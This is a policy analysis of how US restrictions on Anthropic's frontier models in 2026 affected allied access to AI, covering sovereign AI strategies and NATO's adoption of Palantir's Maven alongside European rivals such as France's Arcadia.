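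The two camps are closer on the need for government power than the word "licensing" suggests. Conner accepts that Congress may have to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with disclosure and a right to go to court. Rothrock says he does not oppose careful review, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release, with protection against arbitrary decisions. They still disagree about whether the executive should exercise that power before Congress has defined it. The case for waiting is weaker in an emergency, which is how Sacks described the situation in June, but it grows stronger the longer the administration uses the same informal methods for routine releases.

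Several bills were before Congress in the autumn, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner regards as early attempts at such a framework. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Since the AI Diffusion Rule was repealed in November, no published export rule has singled out frontier models. The Commerce Department can still write to one company privately, as it did in June. A company that doubted the letter's legality would have to either comply while it went to court or risk prosecution.

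## June to December 2026: Allied governments seek secure access to leading models

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its newest models, with no exception for allies. Some allies had only just gained access. Anthropic had been letting organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own computers, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The organisations included health, power, water and communications providers.

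### Requests for exemptions

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. The Telegraph cited a person close to Trump who saw "zero chance" that Britain would get special treatment, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. American officials said any relaxation would probably apply to every country, and the one on 30 June did. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that the order was intended to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether; if that was the aim, exempting Britain would have defeated it.

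Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, were meeting in France that week. At dinner on 15 June, several delegations asked Lutnick about wider access, and diplomats described a plan to admit "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Washington had committed to nothing a week later. The United States later ran a trusted partner programme for companies, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about it. A programme limited to companies might help an ally's power grid but not its armed forces.

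Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider. Days earlier, his government had published a strategy that promised Canadians a choice of AI tools through new alliances, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Japan, South Korea and Britain already belonged to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supply chains, but membership did not exempt them from the order. In November the United States and nine partners signed a Pax Silica declaration that set up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The declaration concerns supply-chain security and does not promise access to models.

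### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 had been on sale for about three days, so few organisations could have depended on it. In *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) called the disruption minimal. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model, but a hospital can usually pause a pilot without harming patients.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the order had direct implications for defence because armed forces use the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity. He did not name a British system that had stopped working. The order did not affect the small models that drones usually carry on board.

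*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) argues that other models could do most of the work Europeans wanted from Fable, except for some cyber defence. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. If an ally loses access to such a tool partway through a search, the remaining flaws stay open to attackers.

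Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists wrote in an open letter to Lutnick that he had taken the best models away from defenders and that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. The second point was a fair argument against the order, but it also suggests that defenders had reasonable substitutes. The order would have done more damage if it had lasted longer or if European governments had already built the models into their services, which Shamir says they mostly had not.

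### What allies had by December

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched the model on 1 September without giving it to the institute. No company had withheld a major model from the institute before. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they’re American companies".

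The White House reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain's regained access depends on goodwill, because the institute still has no legal power to demand a model, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. The access is for testing, so it lets Britain learn what a new model can do but gives British forces no right to use it.

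Much of the money in the table below was promised before the shutdown, so it cannot count as a response to it.

| Measure | Start | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian public computing, C$2 billion | 2024 | Government committed the money |
| British Sovereign AI Unit, £500 million | April 2026 | Invests in companies |
| British AI hardware plan, £1.1 billion | Early June 2026, before the order | Announced |
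| EU technology sovereignty package, €422 billion target | 3 June 2026 | Proposed laws; financing unconfirmed in June |
| G7 "trusted partners" | June 2026 | Discussed, with no American commitment by late June |
| EU cybersecurity agency's tests of Mythos 5 | September 2026 | Under way, but without Mythos 5.1 |
| British tests of unreleased American models | 2023 | Resumed in October 2026, still voluntary |

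The EU's target covers chips, data centres, cloud services and software over a decade, and includes hoped-for investment from all sources. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

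### Building national models

A national model gives a government the most control if domestic engineers train it and it runs on domestic machines, but developing one is expensive. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Shamir. France's Mistral, the EU's strongest contender, was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion in June.

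*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, 2026) calls the gap between the best AI systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a country gains little by matching the leaders and should concentrate on using AI well. If it is large and progress is fast, a country without access to the best models is in serious trouble. In late 2026, open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, but at least six months behind in cyber operations. A national model for drafting supply plans is therefore much easier to justify than one meant to replace Mythos.

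Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, recommends smaller models that need less electricity and fewer data centres. A defence ministry could also adapt an open-weight model to its own work, which would cost far less than training one from scratch.

Sovereign AI funds do not necessarily pay for models. Britain's sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital firm, according to Bennett School (2026), and has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Alphabet, Google's parent. The investment may be good for British science, but it does not help the army replace Claude.

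British developers and the British government also rent computing from American companies. Ineffable Intelligence, a promising British AI company, and the Ministry of Defence have both agreed to use Google's cloud. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, says 90 percent of the government's cloud spending goes to large American providers. In Civo's survey, 72 percent of British IT leaders agreed that innovation requires domestic infrastructure, but only 43 percent said they required their AI work to be hosted under British law. The survey is weak evidence of demand because Civo sells British hosting, and it did not cover the public.

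### Pooling resources

Investing at Meta's 2026 rate for four years would cost $500 billion, or $125 billion a year. No European country could easily afford that, but the yearly cost is only about 0.6 percent of the combined annual output of the G7 countries other than the United States. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that such countries can preserve some independence by working together, though none can match the United States or China on its own.

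Shamir's example of pooling is the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together. It shows that allies can build something none of them would have paid for alone. But it took about 20 years to go from the first plans to service, and an AI model can be out of date within months. The partners also had power over each other, and Germany held up British sales of the aircraft to Saudi Arabia until 2024. A jointly owned model could protect its users from decisions made in Washington but still leave each partner needing the others' consent, unless every partner received its own copy of the weights and the right to change them.

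Smaller steps are already under way. Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which both develop language models, agreed to merge. Canada was also the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence-buying programme, according to RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*. SAFE lets Canadian firms compete for defence contracts, so it could become a way to buy military AI jointly, but it was not designed to train frontier models. In October, Canadian foreign-policy experts proposed a charter for technological cooperation with the EU, according to Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026). A charter would cost less than the other measures and commit its signatories to less.

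### Hosting computers for American companies

Shamir proposes that Europe build data centres that American AI companies need. Anthropic tightened usage limits in March because it was short of capacity, and in May it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until 2029 for part of Colossus, a competitor's data centre. Shamir argues that if such companies also needed European data centres, staff and customers, restricting Europe's access to their models would become expensive for the United States. He points out that Washington let Nvidia sell chips to China partly because China was an important market.

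An anonymous reader replied below the article that the June order had applied to foreign employees inside American laboratories. On this view, the US government controls the company that owns Colossus and could therefore order it to cut Europeans off, even if Europe hosted all of Colossus.

The reader is right about the law, but Shamir's argument requires only that Europe have enough economic weight to make Washington hesitate. The June order weakens that argument, because the administration accepted a shutdown that also cut off Americans. It withdrew the order after 18 days, though, and pressure from business may have contributed. Hosting therefore seems more useful against a lasting restriction than a sudden one.

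A host government could threaten to cut the power in return. This would hurt the American company only if it could not move the work elsewhere, and would make other investors nervous. The threat also takes time to work, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey Lutnick.

Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, more than six times the C$2 billion the Canadian government has committed to public computing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. The government's C$2 billion would cover Anthropic's rent for Colossus for little more than a month. Canada can tax and regulate Meta's site, but Meta decides what runs there. A host country would get a better deal by reserving some of the chips for a domestic operator beyond Washington's direct reach, as the Emirates reportedly did for G42.

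Hosting has physical risks too. In March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third, in Bahrain. Europe's more immediate problems are expensive electricity and slow planning decisions.

### Negotiating guaranteed access

Negotiation costs much less than building a model and could give allies immediate access to the best systems. Britain's October success shows that lobbying can work, but US officials can later withdraw the access they restore. Key notes that a US–UK technology agreement meant to deepen cooperation was already on hold when the June order arrived. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls Washington's approach to controlling such models volatile.

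Britain's nuclear experience suggests that allies should ask for a treaty, since Congress overrode the executive's assurances to Britain in 1946. A treaty on AI would be slow to negotiate, and the Senate might reject it, but a future commerce secretary could not cancel it by letter.

An agreement's terms matter as much as its legal form. An agreement that put current model weights on an ally's air-gapped computers, with permission to keep and adapt them, would protect the ally better than a promise of remote access. But American companies would worry about theft, and the US government would probably want inspections.

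Closer relations with companies are easier to arrange. In October Britain announced a biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money, up to £200 million in technology credits, and support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026). Such projects give the companies a reason to argue for British access, but also make British researchers more dependent on them.

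### What allies could withhold

Winter-Levy and his co-authors think leverage over the supply chain would be useful in almost any future, and most useful in those where AI most threatens smaller countries. The Netherlands has the strongest position in theory, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But a Dutch export ban would mainly slow the construction of new factories. Existing machines would keep making chips, at least until they needed parts or repairs, and models already in use would keep running. The United States could also retaliate by withholding important light sources for the machines, which ASML makes in California.

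South Korea could act faster. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the high-speed memory that new AI chips need, so halting deliveries could slow chip production once stocks ran out. But this would also hurt two of South Korea's largest companies, and the country relies on American troops for its defence. These threats are probably most useful as part of a general bargain that everyone expects to hold, since carrying them out would damage the allies' own supply of chips.

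Britain's main asset is expertise in testing. Institutes in several countries, including the United States, use its evaluation software, Inspect, but Britain cannot withhold it because it is open source. Britain's testers are harder to replace. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, says the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks it "unserious" to base British strategy on the institute for more than two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Without access to new models, the testers will also gradually lose the experience that makes them valuable.

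Foreign revenue gives companies a strong reason to oppose restrictions, but officials can still impose them. Anthropic already wanted to serve its foreign customers in June.

### A model of competition for AI sovereignty

Many of these strategies interact. Buying chips is pointless without electricity, and a rival may respond to one country's expansion with its own. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, represent such connections in a system-dynamics model, a diagram of variables that affect each other over time. It has three levels:

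- A cabinet of AI servers, with its chips, electricity, water and computing power.
- A data centre, which houses many cabinets.
- A country, with its total computing power, skilled workers, data and frontier models.

The main growth loop starts with demand. As a country uses more AI, it runs short of chips, power, water or trained staff. The shortage prompts investment, which adds capacity after a delay and allows more growth. If investment arrives too late, the shortage suppresses demand. Power stations take longer to build than chips take to arrive, so a country can own chips it lacks the power to run. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slower as resources run out. Foreign models, workers and data centres can postpone the slowdown.

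Another loop in the diagram describes an arms race. A rival's growing AI power looks threatening, so the country invests more, and its own growth then threatens the rival. Either side can also try to damage the other's resources through bombing, cyberattacks, economic pressure or campaigns that encourage local opposition to data centres. The Iranian strikes show that such attacks are realistic.

Clancy and Naugle measure sovereignty partly as the computing power a country controls divided by all the computing power it uses. Suppose an ally controls 1 zettaFLOPS, or 10^21 calculations a second, which takes 250,000 H100 chips at the speed they assume. If the ally uses another 3 zettaFLOPS from abroad, the ratio is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If Washington then cuts off the foreign supply, the ratio rises to 1, although the ally has lost three-quarters of its computing power. The ratio is useful only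 alongside their separate measure of national power, which would fall from 4 to 1.

The diagram shows whether each variable raises or lowers another, but not how strongly or quickly, because Clancy and Naugle have not fitted the relationships to data. Their growth curves are hypotheses. A government could use the diagram as a reminder to order electrical transformers along with its chips, but Canada could not use it to decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on data centres, engineers or a share in a joint AI model. The diagram also leaves out efficiency improvements, which could let a country do more with the same machines. Clancy and Naugle plan to turn it into a numerical simulation.

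## 2025–2026: NATO's purchase of Maven and Europe's search for an alternative

In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, for Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), which commands the alliance's operations. Many allied officers were already learning to use Maven while their governments lobbied for access to American language models. By late 2026 NATO was expanding its use of Maven, but several of its European members were trying to do without Palantir at home.

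### From a sensor to a decision

Maven combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors to give officers a picture of the battlefield and speed up their decisions, according to Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, a Reuters report. A simplified example shows the steps:

1. A drone films a wood, and a satellite photographs the same place an hour later. Maven takes in both files and tags them with their time, place and source.
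2. Image-recognition software marks three shapes as probable rocket launchers.
3. Maven compares the two files with earlier reports and puts the launchers on a shared map.
4. Officers see which of their own units are in range. A language model can draft a summary or a list of options.
5. A commander approves a strike, rejects it or asks for another look.

Headquarters did all this before Maven, but their systems often could not exchange data. NATO's operations command said in 2025 that Maven lets people share data from older systems, outside apps and custom software in ways they previously could not (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*).

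Those connections also make Maven hard to replace. Even if an army owns all its data, it would have to connect the replacement to every sensor, map and older system, and convert whatever Maven stores in its own format. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* compares Maven to a smartphone because users can add apps from many sources. Each added app also makes switching harder.

Maven's hosting, updates and maintenance create the same dependence as those of other military AI systems. A particular worry with Maven is that the Palantir employees who maintain it may see secret data.

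Other companies make the language models inside Maven. The Pentagon removed Claude and kept Maven, so the model is probably easier to replace than the rest of the system. But if an ally's officers used an American model over a network, an order like the one of June 2026 could cut off their access to it while the rest of Maven kept working.

### A purchase in six months

NATO bought Maven without inviting competing bids. A SHAPE representative told Rozouvan that the purchase took six months, making it one of the quickest in the alliance's history, and that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at an interoperability exercise in mid-2025, but not to test it formally there alongside other systems, for technical reasons.

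Staff began training on Maven in August 2025, according to a report on the website of UNDEF, Argentina's defence university. The Joint Warfare Centre (2026), which runs NATO's largest exercises, calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled command platform.

All 32 NATO countries have access to Maven, but accounts of its progress differ. Gray reports that NATO declared "full technical operational capability" in June 2026, while Forces News wrote in November of "initial operating capability". The software may be fully installed before most people use it. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the rollout, said senior commanders were enthusiastic but many officers of his own rank preferred to stick with PowerPoint.

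General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's forces in Europe, said he had yet to find anything else that could combine such varied data as flexibly. Reuters reported his remark in November 2026 in *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, published by The Jerusalem Post. TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* cites a senior NATO commander who saw no real European alternative.

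NATO held no competition, so these judgements do not rest on a published comparison. But some of Palantir's competitors agree with them. *Palantir faces growing continental backlash*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, says that Loïc Mougeolle, who runs the French start-up Comand AI, acknowledged that European military software was not yet world-class. Timing also favoured Palantir, because France hopes to have a version of its own system ready for the field by mid-2027, about two years after NATO expected to start using Maven.

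### Palantir's assurance

In October 2026 Ukraine reported restrictions on Starshield, a military service that uses SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russian attacks. American officials, Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations. Some European and Ukrainian officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries.

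A week later Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Europe, told Gray that Maven was different. He said "there are no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn it off remotely. He added that customers have full operational control and decide whether Palantir's employees help run the system, and that any who do would be security-cleared citizens of the customer's country.

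Mosley has an obvious interest in saying so, and he cited no outside inspection. But the claim is plausible for software that runs on a customer's own computers. Claude worked in much the same way on the Pentagon's classified networks.

If Washington forbade Palantir to serve an ally, the installed software could keep running, but Palantir would no longer provide security fixes or connect it to new equipment. That situation roughly matches level 2 on the European Commission's cloud sovereignty scale. Mosley's promise also cannot cover other companies that host the software or supply a language model to it.

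### What governments decided at home

*'A new kind of power'* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026) reports that Palantir holds €1.4 billion of contracts across Europe. That figure includes civilian work, so it measures the company's presence rather than military dependence on it.

Germany has gone furthest in keeping Palantir out of its armed forces. The Bundeswehr excluded the company from its defence cloud project, according to TNW. In April 2026 Thomas Daum, the head of Germany's cyber command, called it "inconceivable" to let a private company's employees into the national military database. Mosley's offer to leave the work to the customer would meet much of his objection if Germany had enough engineers to run Maven alone.

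The Bundeswehr wants to start using its own data platform in 2027. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that none of the shortlisted products matched Palantir's, but that they should meet about 80 percent of the army's needs within a year. How much the missing 20 percent matters depends on whether it consists of convenient features or the ability to follow thousands of targets at once.

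One possible supplier is the German company Helsing, which unveiled an intelligence system called Clarity in November. According to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, Helsing offered to deliver an early version within months to the German brigade in Lithuania, one of the units most likely to fight first in a war with Russia. The Bundeswehr and some NATO bodies already use SitaWare, command software from the Danish company Systematic. Europe has working military command software, but nothing with Maven's scale and track record.

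#### Intelligence services

In June, four days after the United States restricted Anthropic's models, French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on Instagram that France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace Palantir with the French company ChapsVision. But The Star reports that the DGSI had signed a three-year extension with Palantir the previous December. A Palantir executive said the company had been told only that the next renewal would go to a French supplier, so the DGSI could keep using its software until about the end of 2028.

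ChapsVision is seven years old and has bought 29 other companies, combining their products into ArgonOS, a system for analysing data from many sources. Politico reported in May that Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, had also chosen ChapsVision, but the BfV would not comment. The DGSI and the BfV both need to search large files for people and connections. Even if ChapsVision does that well, it would not prove that the company could support a general who has minutes to approve a strike.

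#### The Netherlands, Denmark, Britain and Poland

Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister responsible for buying arms, wants a full European alternative to Palantir within two years. Desmarais reports in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements* that Boswijk told parliament the Dutch forces have used the company's software since 2010, but only on a very limited scale. This limited use should make the software easier to replace. Boswijk expects to need several Dutch and other European suppliers, and told Reuters that Europe's knowledge of the subject was "very fragmented".

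Denmark has a seven-year agreement that includes Maven. It has announced a search for local replacements, Desmarais reports, but the agreement gives it a reason to wait.

Britain chose a closer relationship with Palantir. In 2025 its Ministry of Defence signed a three-year, £240 million contract for software that can exchange data with the Palantir systems used by NATO and other allies. Some British officials want the ministry to reconsider, and the MP Chi Onwurah called the company "an unacceptable point of weakness" in Britain's digital infrastructure. Richard Barrons, a retired general who led the command responsible for such technology, said it would be "crazy" to exclude a world-leading product.

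Poland made a similar choice after hesitating. It signed a letter of intent with Palantir in October 2025 but was reportedly still considering European rivals the following June. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland had signed a contract for Maven. *Demi idiots* (Belfiore, 2026) puts the contract's value at about $300 million. Michał Matlak, who directs a Polish think tank, had argued that Poland should develop its own systems but could not give up tools that had worked in war. Poland borders Russia and Ukraine, so it has more reason than the Netherlands to fear a two-year gap.

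Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told European journalists in Warsaw on 27 November that the officials in charge of European innovation policy were incompetent or cowardly, according to Oren (2026) in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*. Such remarks probably make it harder for Mosley to win over the German government.

### Arcadia

France's alternative to Maven is Arcadia, which also uses AI to combine battlefield data into one picture. The army has developed it with Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, asked whether France should adopt Maven blindly or look for other solutions, according to the report on UNDEF's website.

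The French army tried Arcadia at the Dacian Fall exercise in Romania and at Orion 26 in France. Orion ran from October 2025 to April 2026 and tested new command technology for a French corps and division, according to Ebbutt's *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise 'Orion 26'*. France planned to try Arcadia with allies at a NATO exercise in June 2026, according to Rommen's *NATO drills* (2026).

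Alexandre Lahousse, the deputy head of France's arms procurement agency, told Reuters that the agency would award some contracts by the end of 2026 and have a version ready for the field by mid-2027. *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026) gives a later date for entry into service, the end of 2027 at the earliest. Both dates could be right if a few units receive an early version first.

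#### Berlin's objection

In July Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" for their armed forces. Their declaration named Arcadia and unspecified "comparable German solutions", so it left open whose software they would use.

German officials feared that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones, according to internal notes obtained by Politico and summarised in TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. They wrote that work on Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts" to build a German platform, but accepted that the two systems would have to share information.

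The notes describe all of Arcadia's suppliers as French, though Airbus also has large operations in Germany. The list may change, because Systematic is competing with Thales and ChapsVision for parts of the programme, which is worth billions of euros, according to La Lettre's *Thales : Patrice Caine joue son va-tout* (2026). La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026) reports that the procurement agency is also rewriting its contracts to require open systems that can accept AI from start-ups and from the French defence ministry's own AI agency.

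More suppliers would not fully resolve Berlin's concerns, because France could still control the design and the timing of upgrades. Britain had this problem with the F-35 despite making many of its parts. Germany would be safer with its own copy of the source code and the right to change it. Even without these protections, a French supplier would pose less risk than an American one in some disputes, because France has no equivalent of Washington's power over chips, cloud companies and frontier models.

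The European Commission also declined to treat Arcadia as a common European project. It had set aside €3.3 million in grants, then decided that Arcadia did not meet the criteria, though France may apply again. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Brussels considered the project too French. The money is trivial for a programme of this size, but official European status might have made Arcadia easier to sell to other governments.

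Arcadia also leaves France dependent on American hardware. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, points out that France controls its forces' main AI computer, but the American company Hewlett-Packard designed it and it uses Nvidia chips (RSIS, 2026).

| System or plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maven at NATO | In service, with wider use planned |
| SitaWare in the Bundeswehr | In service |
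| Palantir at the DGSI | In service; ChapsVision named as successor |
| Maven in Poland | Contract signed |
| Arcadia | Prototype, tried in exercises |
| Helsing's Clarity | Unveiled; early version offered to a German brigade |
| German military data platform | Shortlist; use planned from 2027 |
| Dutch alternative | Two-year goal; talks with suppliers |
| Danish alternative | Search announced |
| Franco-German digital backbone | Agreement to examine the idea |

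### Two systems in one operation

Suppose a French division using Arcadia and a Polish division using Maven are defending neighbouring parts of Lithuania in 2028. A French drone reports a parked rocket launcher near the boundary between them, and two minutes later a Polish drone reports one 150 metres from that position. The staff must work out whether there are two launchers or one.

The answer depends on how accurate the drones are. If each drone's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 metres, both north–south and east–west, the chance that two reports of the same launcher are at least 150 metres apart is:

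exp(−150² / (4 × 100²)) ≈ 0.57

A gap that size is therefore quite normal for one launcher. If the standard deviation is only 10 metres, one launcher would almost never produce such a gap, so there are almost certainly two. Arcadia has to send its error estimate with the location, and Maven has to read it correctly. If the estimate is lost between the systems, the Poles may waste a missile or leave a launcher free to fire.

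The two systems also have to share restrictions. If the French mark a nearby hospital as off limits, the mark must appear on Polish screens before Polish artillery fires.

Using Maven in both divisions would solve most of these formatting problems, but it would not settle what each country is willing to show the other. An alliance official said that NATO's members share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). If French rules forbid sending the drone's video to Poland, the Polish staff cannot check the French report against it, whichever software they use.

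Separate systems benefit the whole alliance because a single fault is less likely to leave every member without a picture of the battlefield. If a software flaw or a dispute with Washington disabled Maven, the French division would still have its own picture and could pass parts of it to the Poles by other means.

The amount of work that variety creates depends on how the systems connect. If ten countries have ten different systems and engineers build a translator for each pair, they need 45 translators and must check nine of them whenever one country updates its software. With a common format, they need only ten. Catherine Vautrin, the French armed forces minister, has promised that Arcadia will meet NATO standards. It will almost have to, since French officers at NATO headquarters will be working with Maven whatever the French army uses.

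Exercises can show how well such links work. The US Army's Sword 26 was meant to expose gaps between allies, such as in artillery coordination and battlefield data sharing, according to Army Recognition. But a link that works in an exercise may fail when an enemy jams radios and attacks networks.

### Cloud rules and the defence sector's warning

Command software needs computing infrastructure to run on. The EU's June technology package would apply its strong sovereignty standard to only a small share of public cloud contracts, but defence contracts are obvious candidates because they are sensitive.

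In September, defence sector representatives warned against excluding American providers too quickly. They said European cloud and AI technology was eight to ten years behind and a rushed replacement could create new weaknesses, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026). The F-35 also relies on American digital infrastructure, which European cloud rules cannot change.

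These companies know their own systems, so their warning deserves attention, but they would also pay for much of the move, which gives them a reason to emphasise its difficulty. An eight-year lag is implausible for language models, because open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones. It is more plausible for large cloud services with many built-in tools, though a military network may not need most of those tools.

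The sector recommended a gradual change, and Airbus has begun one by moving some important applications from Amazon to the French cloud company Scaleway. A gradual change makes sense for payroll and design software. For a command system, a ministry could first make sure a reduced version runs on its own machines, and leave the harder work of replacing every American service until later.

### The November assessment

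The Estonian think tank ICDS concluded in *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that European allies must be able to use military AI without the United States, including advanced models for coordinating weapons, cyber operations and other actions. It found that European countries were adopting military AI unevenly and urged them to build an entire European AI industry.

According to ICDS, Europeans had assumed that weapons they bought from the United States would follow the principles for responsible use of AI that NATO members had agreed. ICDS thinks the second Trump administration has moved away from those principles in its competition with China, and cites NSPM-11, the June memorandum on military AI. A European army could therefore have uninterrupted access to an American system but find that the maker had designed it to follow different rules.

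An earlier ICDS brief, *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026), explains why replacing Palantir alone would not be enough. It divides AI into infrastructure, models and applications, and argues that autonomy requires control of all three or uninterrupted access to them. Maven and Arcadia are applications, so an army that owned all of Arcadia's code could still lack replacement chips.

Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Europe would have to spend about $3 trillion over ten years to end its dependence on American and Asian technology, The Star reports. The estimate covers the whole economy and is several times the €422 billion target in the EU's June package. A defence ministry that only wanted to keep its command software and one large model running through a dispute would need to spend far less, provided it had the engineers and the legal right to modify both.
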